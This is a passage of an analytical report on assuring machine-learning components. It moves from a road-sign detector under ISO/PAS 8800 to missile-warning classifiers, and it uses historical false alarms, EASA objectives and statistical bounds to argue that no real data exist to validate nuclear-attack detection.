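*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, shows how the requirements fit together for a component that finds road signs in images from a car's camera.

The vehicle's safety analysis requires the component to detect stop signs in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and locate each sign to within 1.2 metres. These figures make sense only as part of a larger system, because at 25 frames per second a false-detection rate of 1 per cent would produce one false sign every four seconds on average. The car therefore combines several frames before it acts. This helps less if the errors have a common cause, such as fog that affects every frame.

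Hawkins combines the three requirements into a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects how many signs the component finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it places them. Developers must still show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three requirements, because a good result on one could hide a poor result on another. The component must reach the target across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, sign obstruction and sign damage.

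Five data requirements follow from this. The dataset offered as evidence contains about 52,000 images taken on German roads, although the car is meant for the United Kingdom.

| Data requirement | Evidence offered | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | The recording camera differs, but has the same resolution and comparable performance | Whether "comparable" is close enough |
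| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Staff removed images with irrelevant German signs | Whether German street scenes can stand in for British ones |
| Each label encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Training for labelling staff and random checks | How many labelling errors are acceptable |
| Every type of UK sign has equally many examples | Staff merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed-limit signs | Whether the car can treat all wildlife warnings alike |
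| The data represent every viable combination of conditions | Synthetic images made up for a shortage of heavy rain | Which combinations are viable, and whether the synthetic rain is realistic |

Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. Removing German signs does not add the British signs that Germany lacks, so the dataset could satisfy the second requirement and still fail the fourth. The last requirement is also very hard to meet, because the listed conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations and the original dataset averages only about 1,200 images for each of its 43 types of sign. Unless many combinations are impossible, even perfectly distributed real images could not cover them all for every type.

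The developers set aside 20 per cent of the images of each type to choose between candidate models. People who took no part in development then create a separate verification set. It contains extra images of extreme conditions and of combinations that experts consider difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Where no real image is available, the verification team alters an existing one, so some of the evidence for performance in fog comes from images with artificial fog.

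In one such test, the chosen model stayed at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze level measures how strongly the software altered the image, not how far a driver could see. Hawkins wants the component to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, and developers would need further evidence to relate the haze scale to that standard. If the component proved inadequate, they could collect more data, change the design or restrict the system to lighter fog.

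Hawkins presents one pass through a process that would normally involve many. The use case is a teaching example, and it does not cover every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800 or show that a regulator would accept this evidence. It starts from a large collection of real signs, and the developers use synthetic data to add rain or fog to a category they can already photograph.

### Rare crashes and feedback from the road

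Carmakers have several ways to obtain examples of rare dangers. They can plan recording drives to fill gaps in the dataset, for instance by sending cars out on wet nights. On a test track, they can pull a dummy pedestrian into a car's path, which produces real sensor data without endangering anyone. They can also use accident databases to choose which situations to recreate. The bibliography of ISO 21448 lists several such sources, including British road-accident statistics and a German programme that investigates accidents in depth.

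Simulation can produce situations that would be too dangerous to stage. Abbaspour and colleagues describe Adver-City, a dataset made with the driving simulator CARLA. Its scenes recreate dangerous road layouts from real accident reports, with glare or heavy fog added.

Developers can use records from cars on the road to correct the dataset. ISO 21448 requires them to monitor vehicles in the field, partly to check whether their pre-release risk estimate was accurate. ISO/PAS 8800 covers collecting field data and retraining, revalidating and reapproving the model. In what the Qualcomm paper calls a "data flywheel", software flags cases that the model may have got wrong, annotators correct the labels, and developers retrain the model and send it back to the cars. Retraining can unpredictably change behaviour that earlier tests had verified, so developers need to test more than the case they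 meant to fix.

This works because vehicles drive so many miles. By early 2026, according to Abbaspour and colleagues, Tesla had collected data from more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving, and Waymo was using data from over 100 million autonomous miles. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about 900 times in 9 billion miles. Developers would still have to find it in the records, but they could often do so by searching for crashes or sudden braking by the driver.

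A missile-warning service could use this method to correct false alarms, because wildfires, reflections and harmless launches keep occurring. The method would not work for missed nuclear attacks, because the first real example would come from an attack that the classifier should already have recognised.

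## Which real missile-warning data exist and which do not

The United States has watched for missiles with radars since 1960 and with satellites since 1970. The archives should contain records of thousands of real launches and many more harmless events, but none of a nuclear attack. How useful these records are to a developer depends on whether the task is to detect a launch, identify the missile, estimate a raid's size and targets, or judge whether a nuclear attack is under way.

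Armed forces keep their missile-warning records secret. Public sources give only counts of events that the sensors should have seen, which set a rough upper limit on the number of usable examples.

### Detecting a launch

Space launches are the easiest positive examples to obtain. There have been more than 200 orbital launch attempts every year since 2023. Rockets launch from known sites, and operators announce most launches, so analysts can label the infrared record with near certainty. Tests of long-range missiles are rarer but closer to what a warning system is built to detect. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of every such test. When both sides follow that agreement, analysts know how to label a test before it happens.

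Recent wars have added many more missile launches. The Long War Journal's *Iranian ballistic missile operations from 2024–2026* (2026) lists 15 operations, compiled from government statements, news reports and social media. Its estimates add up to about 2,400 missiles, well over half of them from the war of February to April 2026. American satellites probably recorded most of these launches. *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026) quotes General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, as saying that his forces detect them and pass on the information in real time. The United States does not publish how many launches they miss.

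Harmless events are far more numerous. According to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page from a Washington research institute, the US Air Force detected and tracked 8,000 infrared events in 2014 and more than 7,000 in the first eight months of 2015. These events include fires, explosions and plane crashes. At the 2015 rate, there would be about 100,000 in a decade.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports an investigation for the US Senate into how often warning crews had to assess events. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, after the sensors picked up something real or someone changed the sensors' configuration. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America.

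Even for this task, the archive has gaps. A launch that no sensor detected leaves no record unless other evidence reveals it, so faint plumes and launches under thick cloud are probably under-represented. The archive also lacks the background of a nuclear war. No warning satellite now in service has recorded a missile plume against the glare of nuclear explosions and the fires they start. China carried out the last atmospheric nuclear test in October 1980, decades before any of these satellites was launched.

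### Identifying the missile type

To identify a missile, analysts need earlier records of the same design. Hart and Goldwater wrote that satellites in 1980 compared each infrared signature, the heat pattern of a burning motor, with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. According to CSIS, the National Air and Space Intelligence Center now keeps a catalogue of signatures from missiles, aircraft and other military equipment.

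Real examples are plentiful only for some types. The recent wars have produced many records of short- and medium-range missiles, which fly quite differently from intercontinental ones. On the most economical path, ignoring the atmosphere and the Earth's rotation, the speed v that a missile needs when its motor stops depends on the distance d to the target:

v² = (2μ/R) · s/(1 + s), where s = sin(d/2R)

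Here R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), μ measures the strength of its gravity (398,600 km³/s²), and the angle is in radians. To hit a target 1,500 km away, roughly the distance from western Iran to just beyond Israel, a missile needs a speed of about 3.6 km per second and climbs to about 350 km. To hit a target 9,000 km away, it needs about 7.0 km per second and climbs to about 1,300 km. The longer-range missile has to burn longer or accelerate harder, usually with more stages, so its infrared record has a different shape.

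Examples of intercontinental missile flights come almost entirely from tests, and countries choose test routes for safety and convenience. Russia usually fires its land-based missiles eastwards from Plesetsk to Kamchatka, whereas an attack on the United States would cross the Arctic. North Korea has fired its longest-range missiles almost straight up, so that they come down in nearby seas. A classifier trained on these flights might recognise the motor of an attacking missile but still misjudge the missile, because the viewing angle and the path would both be new.

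Some missile designs have no earlier sensor record. Russia first used its intermediate-range Oreshnik missile in war in November 2024, against the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Until sensors have observed a new missile in flight, developers can train a classifier only to report that the type is unknown.

The labels are also less certain than those for launch detection. The Long War Journal could not establish the missile type for nine of the 15 Iranian operations it lists, so it marked the type as unspecified, in most cases with an assumed range class. Governments probably have better labels because they can examine wreckage and intercepted signals, but an intercepted missile may leave little wreckage.

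### Estimating a raid's size and targets

The Long War Journal estimates that Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024 and 180 to 200 that October. Iran fired another 550 to 570 over 12 days in June 2025, and more than 1,400 over 40 days in 2026. The first day of the 2026 war was the heaviest, with 315 missiles according to national figures collected in Defence Industry Europe's *Iran launches 315 missiles and 294 drones in retaliation during first day*. Russia could launch about as many land-based intercontinental missiles in a nuclear attack, since it has somewhat more than 300.

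They were not all launched at once, however. The Spectator Australia put Iran's salvos in June 2025 at 40 to 50 missiles, and judged that salvos of ten or more had become the exception in the first days of the 2026 war. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that Iran had launched more than 500 ballistic missiles by the fourth day, and that the rate then fell sharply. Israel said that it had disabled 70 per cent of Iran's launchers by day 16. Most of the raids on record are therefore small for a reason that would not apply to a country starting a nuclear war, which would still have all its launchers.

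Russia's attacks on Ukraine are even larger by count, at up to 700 missiles and drones a day according to CSIS. Most of these are drones, though, whose small engines look very different from a ballistic missile's plume.

The table compares the available records with a large nuclear attack. The last column describes a plausible attack, since nobody knows what form a real one would take.

| | Tests and space launches | Conventional raids | Large nuclear attack |
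|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Usually one; 16 in a Soviet submarine's test salvo in 1991 | Dozens at a time, up to about 300 in a day | Possibly hundreds |
| Timing | Isolated and usually announced | Spread over hours, days or weeks | Possibly within minutes |
| Trajectory | Into orbit or along test ranges | Mostly under 2,000 km | Across the Arctic, with shorter flights from submarines |
| Missile type | Known designs and some new ones | Short- and medium-range, usually with one warhead | Intercontinental and submarine-launched, many with several warheads |
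| Sensors | Working normally | Some radars damaged | Some destroyed or disturbed by nuclear explosions |

Unlike an attack, harmless background events such as fires and reflections have no missile type or trajectory, and they do not start together in the places where a country keeps its missiles. Data on them are useful for teaching a classifier what to ignore, but not for teaching it to count the missiles in a raid.

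The 2026 war produced records from damaged sensor networks. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reported hits on radars and satellite communications at American bases in five Gulf countries, and *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’* (Novelly, 2026) quoted Whiting confirming that Iran had struck key radars. These records are valuable because an attacker would probably strike the sensors early. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy much of the ground network, and that the full system might work only briefly after the first detection. But the satellites survived the Iranian strikes, and no record shows how the network performs after a nuclear explosion.

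Target labels are less reliable than the number of missiles suggests. The United Arab Emirates reported intercepting 135 of the 137 missiles fired at it on the first day, according to Defence Industry Europe. When a missile lands, analysts know where it was going, but when it is intercepted, they have to calculate the intended target from its track. The learned component would perform the same calculation, so a classifier trained on such labels would learn to reproduce the existing software, including its errors.

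### Judging whether the raid is a nuclear attack

There are no positive examples for this task. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) say there is also "zero actual data" on the signs that might precede an attack. They add that these signs would be ambiguous even if someone had recorded them. A country preparing to strike first could look much like one preparing to retaliate against an attack it believes is coming.

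During the Cold War, the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, built a computer model called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and indicate when Soviet leaders would need to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues describe how intelligence officers often submitted information that matched their leaders' fear of an American first strike, and how the model's output then reinforced that fear. Although the model had plenty of inputs, there was no recorded attack that anyone could have used to correct them.

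Every conventional missile raid is a negative example because it involved no nuclear weapons. Raids from Iran are of limited use, however. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so a classifier could label all 15 operations correctly just by learning that launches from Iran are conventional. Launches by nuclear-armed states are more useful, such as Russia's launch of the Oreshnik, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. There are few of these, and most involve much shorter ranges than an attack on the United States would.

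The hardest negative examples are events that crews at first took seriously. In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater studied, only four events led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. First, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a launch. Then someone fed simulated attack data into the live computers. In the third event, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands for training, and the predicted danger area of one looked unusual. Finally, a computer failed in June 1980. Only the third event involved actual missiles. No event had ever led to a missile attack conference, the next stage, which includes the president.

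### Four false alarms and the conditions they revealed

A false alarm shows that the system encountered a condition its designers had not accounted for. The four best-known false alarms had different causes, and engineers could design for each condition only after it had occurred.

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a massive missile attack after detecting the moon rising over Norway. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, and may match the echo to the latest pulse. The moon's echo takes more than two and a half seconds to return, and the radar sends many more pulses in that time. For example, a radar that sends 25 pulses a second can measure distances up to 6,000 km without confusion. If the moon is 387,500 km away, its echo returns after 64 complete intervals between pulses and appears to come from an object 3,500 km away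 (387,500 − 64 × 6,000 = 3,500).

The designers had planned for objects within the radar's range, but not for a much more distant object large enough to return an echo. Officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. No missiles arrived, and engineers traced the echoes to the moon and changed the system to reject them. A classifier trained only on the radar data could not have taken Khrushchev's location into account, because those data did not include it.

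The failure on 3 June 1980 began after the sensor data had been analysed correctly. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) constantly sent test messages to other command posts, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos, so screens showed figures such as 2, 200 and 2,020. Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

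Within minutes all the command posts concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors themselves showed no missiles, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and they differed between command posts. NORAD found the fault by running the system again in the same configuration, which produced a second false alarm on 6 June.

The tests had not covered faults that altered outgoing messages, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. GAO (1985), the auditing office of the US Congress, blamed lax test procedures as well as the chip. NORAD later added such a display, gave the test messages a different format and introduced checks for altered data. Its staff estimated that equipment produced false information two or three times a year, but they had kept no record of these incidents until June 1980, so a developer would have had no earlier examples for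 training a classifier to recognise them.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missile launches. The satellites viewed the missile fields from a shallow angle so that rising missiles would stand out against dark space. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, a satellite and high clouds over the fields lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. The system had been in regular service for only about a year, and its designers had not adequately accounted for this combination of season, hour, cloud and viewing angle.

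Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the system gave the warning its highest level of confidence, while Petrov put the chance of a real attack at about 50 per cent. Ground radars then found no missiles, and a later investigation traced the warning to a reflection from clouds. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the display should have shown the flash that the sensor measured and left the interpretation to the crew. The dataset should also keep the sensor measurement, because developers who reuse a record containing only the system's conclusion, "missile launch", cannot discover the reflection.

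The last case involved a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched on 25 January 1995 from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger than the rockets usually launched there, and on a Russian warning radar its stages and steep climb looked like those of a submarine-launched missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, but within minutes the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Experts disagree about how close Russia came to a serious response.

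Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. More radar tracks would not have supplied that information. The 1980 failure also involved something outside the sensor data. More records of moonrises and clouds could have helped with the other two false alarms, if the designers had known to collect them.

In EASA's terms, the 1983 reflection was close to a corner case if the designers had listed all four conditions. If they had overlooked one, it was a "novelty", and counting records would not have revealed it.

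### Why the usable data are fewer still

There are far fewer independent examples than missiles. The missiles Iran fired over 40 days in 2026 all came from one country in one season and were of a limited number of types. For estimating the size of a raid, each example is a whole raid. Even if analysts divide the long campaigns into salvos, they get perhaps hundreds of examples, which have much in common.

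Secrecy limits who can use and check these records. The US Space Force waited until September 2020 to disclose that its satellites had detected Iranian missiles fired at Americans in Iraq that January, according to the CSIS page on SBIRS. War on the Rocks notes that the United States also classifies and encrypts data from the sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Outside researchers therefore cannot check the data for wrong labels. A Space Force colonel said the service discards most of its infrared data, so some records may no longer exist. SIPRI lists a lack of good-quality data among the factors that could slow the use of AI in nuclear forces.

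Records from one generation of sensors may not suit the next. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Warfighter Heritage* says that the satellites first deployed in 1970 had detectors designed solely for long-range missiles. Their successors, the SBIRS satellites, observe short-wave and mid-wave infrared. The Pentagon wanted them to be three times as sensitive and to look at each place twice as often. If they do look twice as often, engineers can discard half of the new measurements to imitate the old sensor, but they cannot recover what the old sensor did not record.

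The first dedicated SBIRS satellite in a fixed position above the equator dates from 2011, so the main archive in the current format is about 15 years old. Albon (2025), in *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*, reported a delay to the first satellite of the generation after SBIRS. There will be few real examples from the new sensors until satellites of that type have been in orbit for some time.

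Analysts may also have to discard records they cannot interpret, which shrinks the data further. The four Gulf states in CSIS's study counted different things. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia reported interceptions, while the Emirates reported both detections and interceptions until 9 March and only detections afterwards. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* describes a similar problem with missiles that fail in flight. Commentators often applied a failure rate reported for Iran's April 2024 attack to later ones, although the blog's estimate for October 2024 is only about 10 per cent, or about 20 failures in a raid of 200 missiles. Analysts cannot label the tracks reliably unless they can tell which missiles failed and which were intercepted.

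Records of even well-documented false alarms can be incomplete. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, revealed a third false warning in 1980 that had been missing from public accounts for decades. The details of that warning remain classified.

A state with a short warning history has much less data of every kind. The United States can draw on more than half a century of satellite records. China began deploying warning satellites only in about the past decade, and Russia had none working for much of 2015, before it launched a new type. An ally could share records, but they would come from different sensors viewing other regions from other angles.

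China's priorities make this shortage more serious. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm because they fear that a surprise strike could disarm them. A system built on that preference would use a low alert threshold, so to keep false alarms rare, its developers would need an especially large and varied set of data on harmless events, which a young warning service has had the least time to collect.

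The table lists what remains for each task, by public counts. It includes records that governments probably hold but do not release.

| Task | Real positive examples | Real negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Thousands: space launches, missile tests and about 2,400 Iranian missiles since 2024 | Thousands a year: fires, explosions, aircraft crashes, reflections |
| Identifying the missile type | Many for short- and medium-range missiles; fewer for intercontinental ones, nearly all from tests; none for designs that have not flown | Space rockets and missiles of other known types |
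| Estimating a raid's size and targets | Conventional raids, mostly with tens of missiles at a time; no large intercontinental raid | Single launches, harmless background and a few false reports of mass raids |
| Judging whether a nuclear attack is under way | None | Conventional raids, tests and training launches, and a small number of serious false alarms |

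## Testing the attack class against the data requirements

Suppose a defence ministry wants a learned component that takes in infrared records, radar records and intelligence reports, and outputs whether a nuclear missile attack is under way. The ministry is following EASA's objectives voluntarily, and an independent reviewer will check whether it meets each one.

### Which objectives the developers could meet

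Developers can meet several objectives without any record of an attack. They can write down what the component must achieve (DA-02), such as a miss rate below 1 per cent, write data quality requirements (DA-04), and keep every dataset under configuration control (CM-01).

Stating the ODD (DA-03) is harder. For the sensors and their surroundings, archives show the range of each parameter, such as season or cloud cover, and how often each value occurs. The developers also need parameters for the attack: the number and types of missile, their launch sites and targets, and the time between launches. Intelligence about an opponent's arsenal sets outer limits on these values, but nobody knows how often each value within the limits would occur. The limits also change as countries build new missiles, and EASA wants confidence that the data apply to the period in which the component will be used.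 The experts who review the ODD (DA-07) would know the sensors well, but none has seen an attack.

Developers can meet the data collection requirement (DM-01) for harmless events but not for the attack class. The requirement for an independent test set (DM-06) has the same problem. Developers can reserve real fires, reflections and conventional raids for testing, but the attacks in the test set would have to be synthetic. If they came from the same simulator as the training attacks, the two sets could pass a check for shared data points, but they would share all the simulator's mistaken assumptions and so would not be independent in any useful sense.

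If developers measure coverage by counting real records separately for the attack class, every cell of the grid is empty, including those for all the pairs of parameters that EASA expects the final evaluation to cover (LM-16).

EASA also asks developers to test the model's robustness (LM-13) on edge and corner cases, on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, and on adversarial cases, which testers design to make it fail. For a landing system, these tests supplement thousands of ordinary landings. But any real attack might be out-of-distribution for a classifier trained without real attacks, so most of the evidence about missed attacks would have to come from these supplementary tests.

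The table gives a verdict on each objective, based on real data.

| Objective | What the developers could show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02: write the component's requirements | A target for each error rate | Met |
| DA-03: define the ODD | Sensor conditions with their frequencies; only outer limits for attacks | Partly met |
| DA-04: write data quality requirements | A full set of checkable properties | Met |
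| DA-07: have experts validate the ODD and requirements | A sound review of the sensor conditions, informed guesses about attacks | Partly met |
| DM-01: collect data across the ODD | Many harmless events, no attacks | Not met |
| DM-02: label the data correctly | Reliable labels for most harmless events, no attacks to label | Partly met |
| DM-06: form independent datasets | A real test set for false alarms only | Not met |
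| DM-07: verify completeness and representativeness | Every attack cell empty, no distribution to compare with | Not met |
| LM-04 and LM-14: give and check a bound on future error | A bound on false alarms, none on misses | Partly met |
| LM-09: measure performance on the test set | A false-alarm rate, no miss rate | Partly met |
| LM-13: test robustness | Unusual harmless events and invented attacks | Partly met |
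| LM-16: cover all pairs of ODD parameters | No pair covered for attacks | Not met |
| DA-10: verify every requirement | No evidence for the required miss rate | Not met |
| CM-01: control versions of the data | A complete history of every dataset | Met |

The objectives marked "met" concern documents and procedures, so the ministry could submit extensive, sound evidence that contained nothing about how often the component would miss an attack.

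### A distribution that the opponent chooses

To show that a dataset is representative, developers need to know the distribution of inputs in operation. They can use the archive to estimate this distribution for harmless events, but they have no real data for attacks. If they ran a chi-square test on the attack class, the expected counts would be their own assumptions, and the test would show only whether the dataset matched those assumptions.

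Monitoring the inputs during operation would not solve this. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, that "an essential prerequisite" for performance guarantees is that inputs fit the distribution identified during development. For the attack class, a monitor could only compare a real attack with the developers' guess at what one would look like. If the two differed, the monitor might correctly warn that the classifier was unreliable, but the warning would come during the attack.

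Engineers also lack records of some natural dangers, such as extremely rare storms, but an opponent, unlike a storm, plans an attack with the defender's warning system in mind. An average over test cases can therefore be badly misleading. In an invented example, developers test ten forms of attack, and the classifier recognises 99 per cent of the attacks in nine of them and 20 per cent in the tenth. It recognises 91 per cent overall if all ten forms are equally likely, but only 20 per cent if the opponent knows or guesses which form is the weak one and uses it.

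Some aims limit the forms an attack could take. A country that wanted to destroy hundreds of missile silos, for example, would need hundreds of warheads. Developers can use such limits to narrow the ODD, but not to estimate how often each form of attack would occur. Smaller attacks could take many more forms.

### What a run of successes would prove

Statistics gives a precise answer to how many real attacks a test would need. Let m be the classifier's true miss rate. If it faces n independent attacks, the chance that it recognises all of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. Testers who see no misses can reject any value of m for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The largest value left is the 95 per cent upper bound:

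m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The approximation comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. By the same calculation, carmakers must drive three times the acceptable distance between events without seeing one.

| Real attacks, all recognised | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

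When n = 0, the exponent 1/n is undefined, but the original expression can still be evaluated. Any number raised to the power of zero is 1, so an empty test is equally compatible with every miss rate from 0 to 100 per cent, and the upper bound is therefore 100 per cent.

Showing that the classifier meets the ministry's requirement of a miss rate below 1 per cent would take 299 attacks if it recognised them all, or 473 if it missed one. An attack with 300 missiles counts as a single example, because the classifier makes one judgement about it. The attacks would also have to come from the same distribution as those the classifier will face, but an opponent who learned from earlier attempts would change that distribution.

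A Bayesian statistician would avoid the bound of 100 per cent by starting with a belief about the miss rate and updating it with each test. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely at first, the average miss rate is 50 per cent. After 299 tests without a miss, it falls to 1 in 301, about 0.3 per cent. With no tests it stays at 50 per cent, which comes entirely from the starting belief. An expert who understands the sensors may have good reasons to start with a lower rate, but a reviewer would have to judge those reasons without any test results to support them.

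### What harmless events can prove

The same formula bounds the false-alarm rate, for which developers have data. In 2015, American satellites recorded infrared events at a rate of about 100,000 a decade. If a classifier sorted a decade of independent harmless events without a false alarm, the upper bound would be 3/100,000, or about one false alarm in 33,000 events.

This evidence is useful but still weak for a nuclear warning system. To show an error rate below one in a million, the developers would need about 3 million harmless events without an error, which would take nearly 300 years to collect at the 2015 rate. Treating each satellite image as a separate example would increase the count, but a hundred images of one forest fire have the same cause, so they provide far less evidence than a hundred independent examples.

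The bound also holds only if the future resembles the past. The false alarms of 1960, 1980, 1983 and 1995 all came from conditions that the people or systems involved were not prepared for, and new satellites will introduce others. McDonnell and colleagues point out that crises and wars are rare and usually differ from one another, so most of the data available for training describe ordinary competition between states. A false-alarm rate measured over a long quiet period may not apply in a crisis, when armed forces behave differently and crews most need to rely on the system.

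### What an alarm would mean

A crew that receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is that an attack is really under way. Bayes' rule calculates this from the prior p, which is the probability of an attack before the alarm, the detection rate d, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and the false-alarm rate f:

P(attack, given an alarm) = d·p / [d·p + f·(1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance of a correct alarm, and the denominator is the chance of any alarm. If, for illustration, the prior and the false-alarm rate were both one in a million per event, roughly 10,000 events a year would mean about one attack and one false alarm a century.

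| Detection rate | Probability of attack after an alarm | Probability of attack without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 in 1.1 million |

Even with an excellent detection rate (d), an alarm would be correct at most about half the time, because attacks are as rare as false alarms. The developers could not measure d, so they would not know which row of the table applied. The last column, which covers the absence of an alarm, matters just as much. At a detection rate of 0.99, the absence of an alarm makes an attack a hundred times less likely. At 0.1 it hardly changes the probability, so a crew that was reassured by it could be badly wrong.

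The assumed false-alarm rate is also lower than the data could establish. If the crew instead used the bound of one in 33,000 from a decade without false alarms, the probability of attack after an alarm would be only about 3 per cent, even at a detection rate of 0.99.

In a severe crisis the prior would be higher. If it rose to one in 10,000 and the false-alarm rate stayed at one in a million, the probability of an attack after an alarm would be 0.99 at the highest detection rate in the table and 0.91 at the lowest. The uncertainty about d would then matter less, but the result would depend heavily on the prior. The prior can't be estimated from records of past attacks, so it would have to come from a political judgement about the opponent.

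The lack of real attack data affects any plan to attach confidence scores to warnings, as the Defense Innovation Unit requested in September 2026 for space and missile threats. Testers test such scores by collecting all the alerts scored at, say, 90 per cent and checking whether nine in ten were correct. They can do this for launches but not for nuclear attacks, because there are no correct attack alerts to count.

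### Why reweighting cannot fill an empty category

Developers who have too few examples of some condition often correct the imbalance by giving those examples more weight. Let q(x) be how often an input x occurs in operation and p(x) how often it occurs in the dataset. The expected error in operation is then:

average over the dataset of [q(x) / p(x)] · L(x)

L(x) is the model's error on x. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, 100 of them taken at night, but the system will work at night half the time. Each night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each daytime image a weight of about 0.5. Night and daytime images then each make up half of the weighted data.

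The correction makes the estimate less certain because the estimate then depends heavily on a few images. This loss can be measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each record. Here it is about 396, so the 10,000 weighted images give an estimate roughly as precise as 396 images drawn directly from operation would. If the dataset had only one night image, that image would get a weight of 5,000 and the effective sample size would drop to four.

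With no night images, p(x) is zero for every night scene and the ratio is undefined. Instead of reporting an error, a computer program might average over the images that exist and produce a figure for daytime performance, which a careless reader could mistake for overall performance.

Developers cannot make up for a dataset without attacks by reweighting or augmenting the data. Even if they multiply the penalty for a missed attack by a million, it never applies during training because the data contain no attacks to miss. They also have no attack examples to copy, rotate or crop.

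Transfer learning comes closer to a solution. Developers take a model trained on one task with plenty of data, such as recognising launches, and retrain it with a smaller set of examples from a related task. EASA notes that this can be very useful when the new task has limited data, but still applies nearly all its data objectives to that task, including those on collection, independence and completeness. The method requires fewer examples, but retraining with labels for a new category and testing the result both require some examples of that category.

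### The reply that launches are already known

A supporter of the classifier could answer that the attack class is not empty, because a nuclear attack is just many missile launches and sensors have recorded thousands of those. On this view, developers can train the classifier on individual launches.

This reply is convincing for detection. A rocket motor produces the same plume whether the missile carries a nuclear warhead, a conventional one or test instruments, so developers can measure how often a detector misses real launches. If a detector had caught all of the roughly 2,400 missiles that Iran has fired since 2024, and the launches were independent, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about one in 800. The launches were too similar to be fully independent, but even a few hundred independent ones would give a useful bound.

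A large attack should also be easier to detect than a single launch. If a detector misses 5 per cent of launches and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all of five launches is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million. This calculation doesn't hold if the misses share a cause. If a single fault, such as a damaged ground station, hides every launch on 1 per cent of occasions, the system misses at least 1 per cent of attacks, however many missiles they contain. An attack would make such faults more likely, and the archive has few records of them.

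The reply is only partly convincing for identifying missiles and estimating raid size. The archive covers many missile types but no large intercontinental raid, and an error in separating neighbouring tracks may appear only when there are very many tracks.

The reply is weak when the task is to judge intent. By Bayes' rule, an observation raises the odds of a nuclear attack relative to an alternative only if it is more likely in a nuclear attack. If a conventional strike would produce exactly the same sensor records, those records leave the odds between the two unchanged, and more examples of launches cannot alter that. The classifier would have to rely on context.

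Peacetime data are least reliable for judging context. McDonnell and colleagues point out that the same act can have different meanings in peacetime, a crisis and a war. One of their examples is a decision-support system that has learned to treat a massive cyberattack as possible grounds for nuclear retaliation. In a war that has already killed thousands of people, an opponent might choose a cyberattack instead of a missile strike to reduce the violence, and the system would misinterpret this attempt to de-escalate. In another example, a headquarters loses contact with several early-warning sensors, and a system trained for early warning has to interpret the loss, which could result from a technical fault or an attack. These hypothetical cases are based on a literature review and expert workshops, so they show how such an error could arise but not how often it would.

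These cases also show a flaw in reweighting conventional raids to resemble a nuclear one. Reweighting changes how often each kind of input occurs but assumes that its correct label stays the same. If the same launch should be labeled differently in peacetime and in war, and the input lacks the context to tell the two apart, no set of weights can be right for both.

A raid can be so large that a nuclear attack is almost the only plausible explanation, as it would be if 300 intercontinental missiles were heading for another country's nuclear forces. But engineers could write a rule for such raids by hand. A trained classifier would be most useful for one missile or a handful, when a test gone wrong, a conventional strike and a limited nuclear attack could look alike. Knowledge of ordinary launches helps least in those cases.

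### The same problem in reactor security

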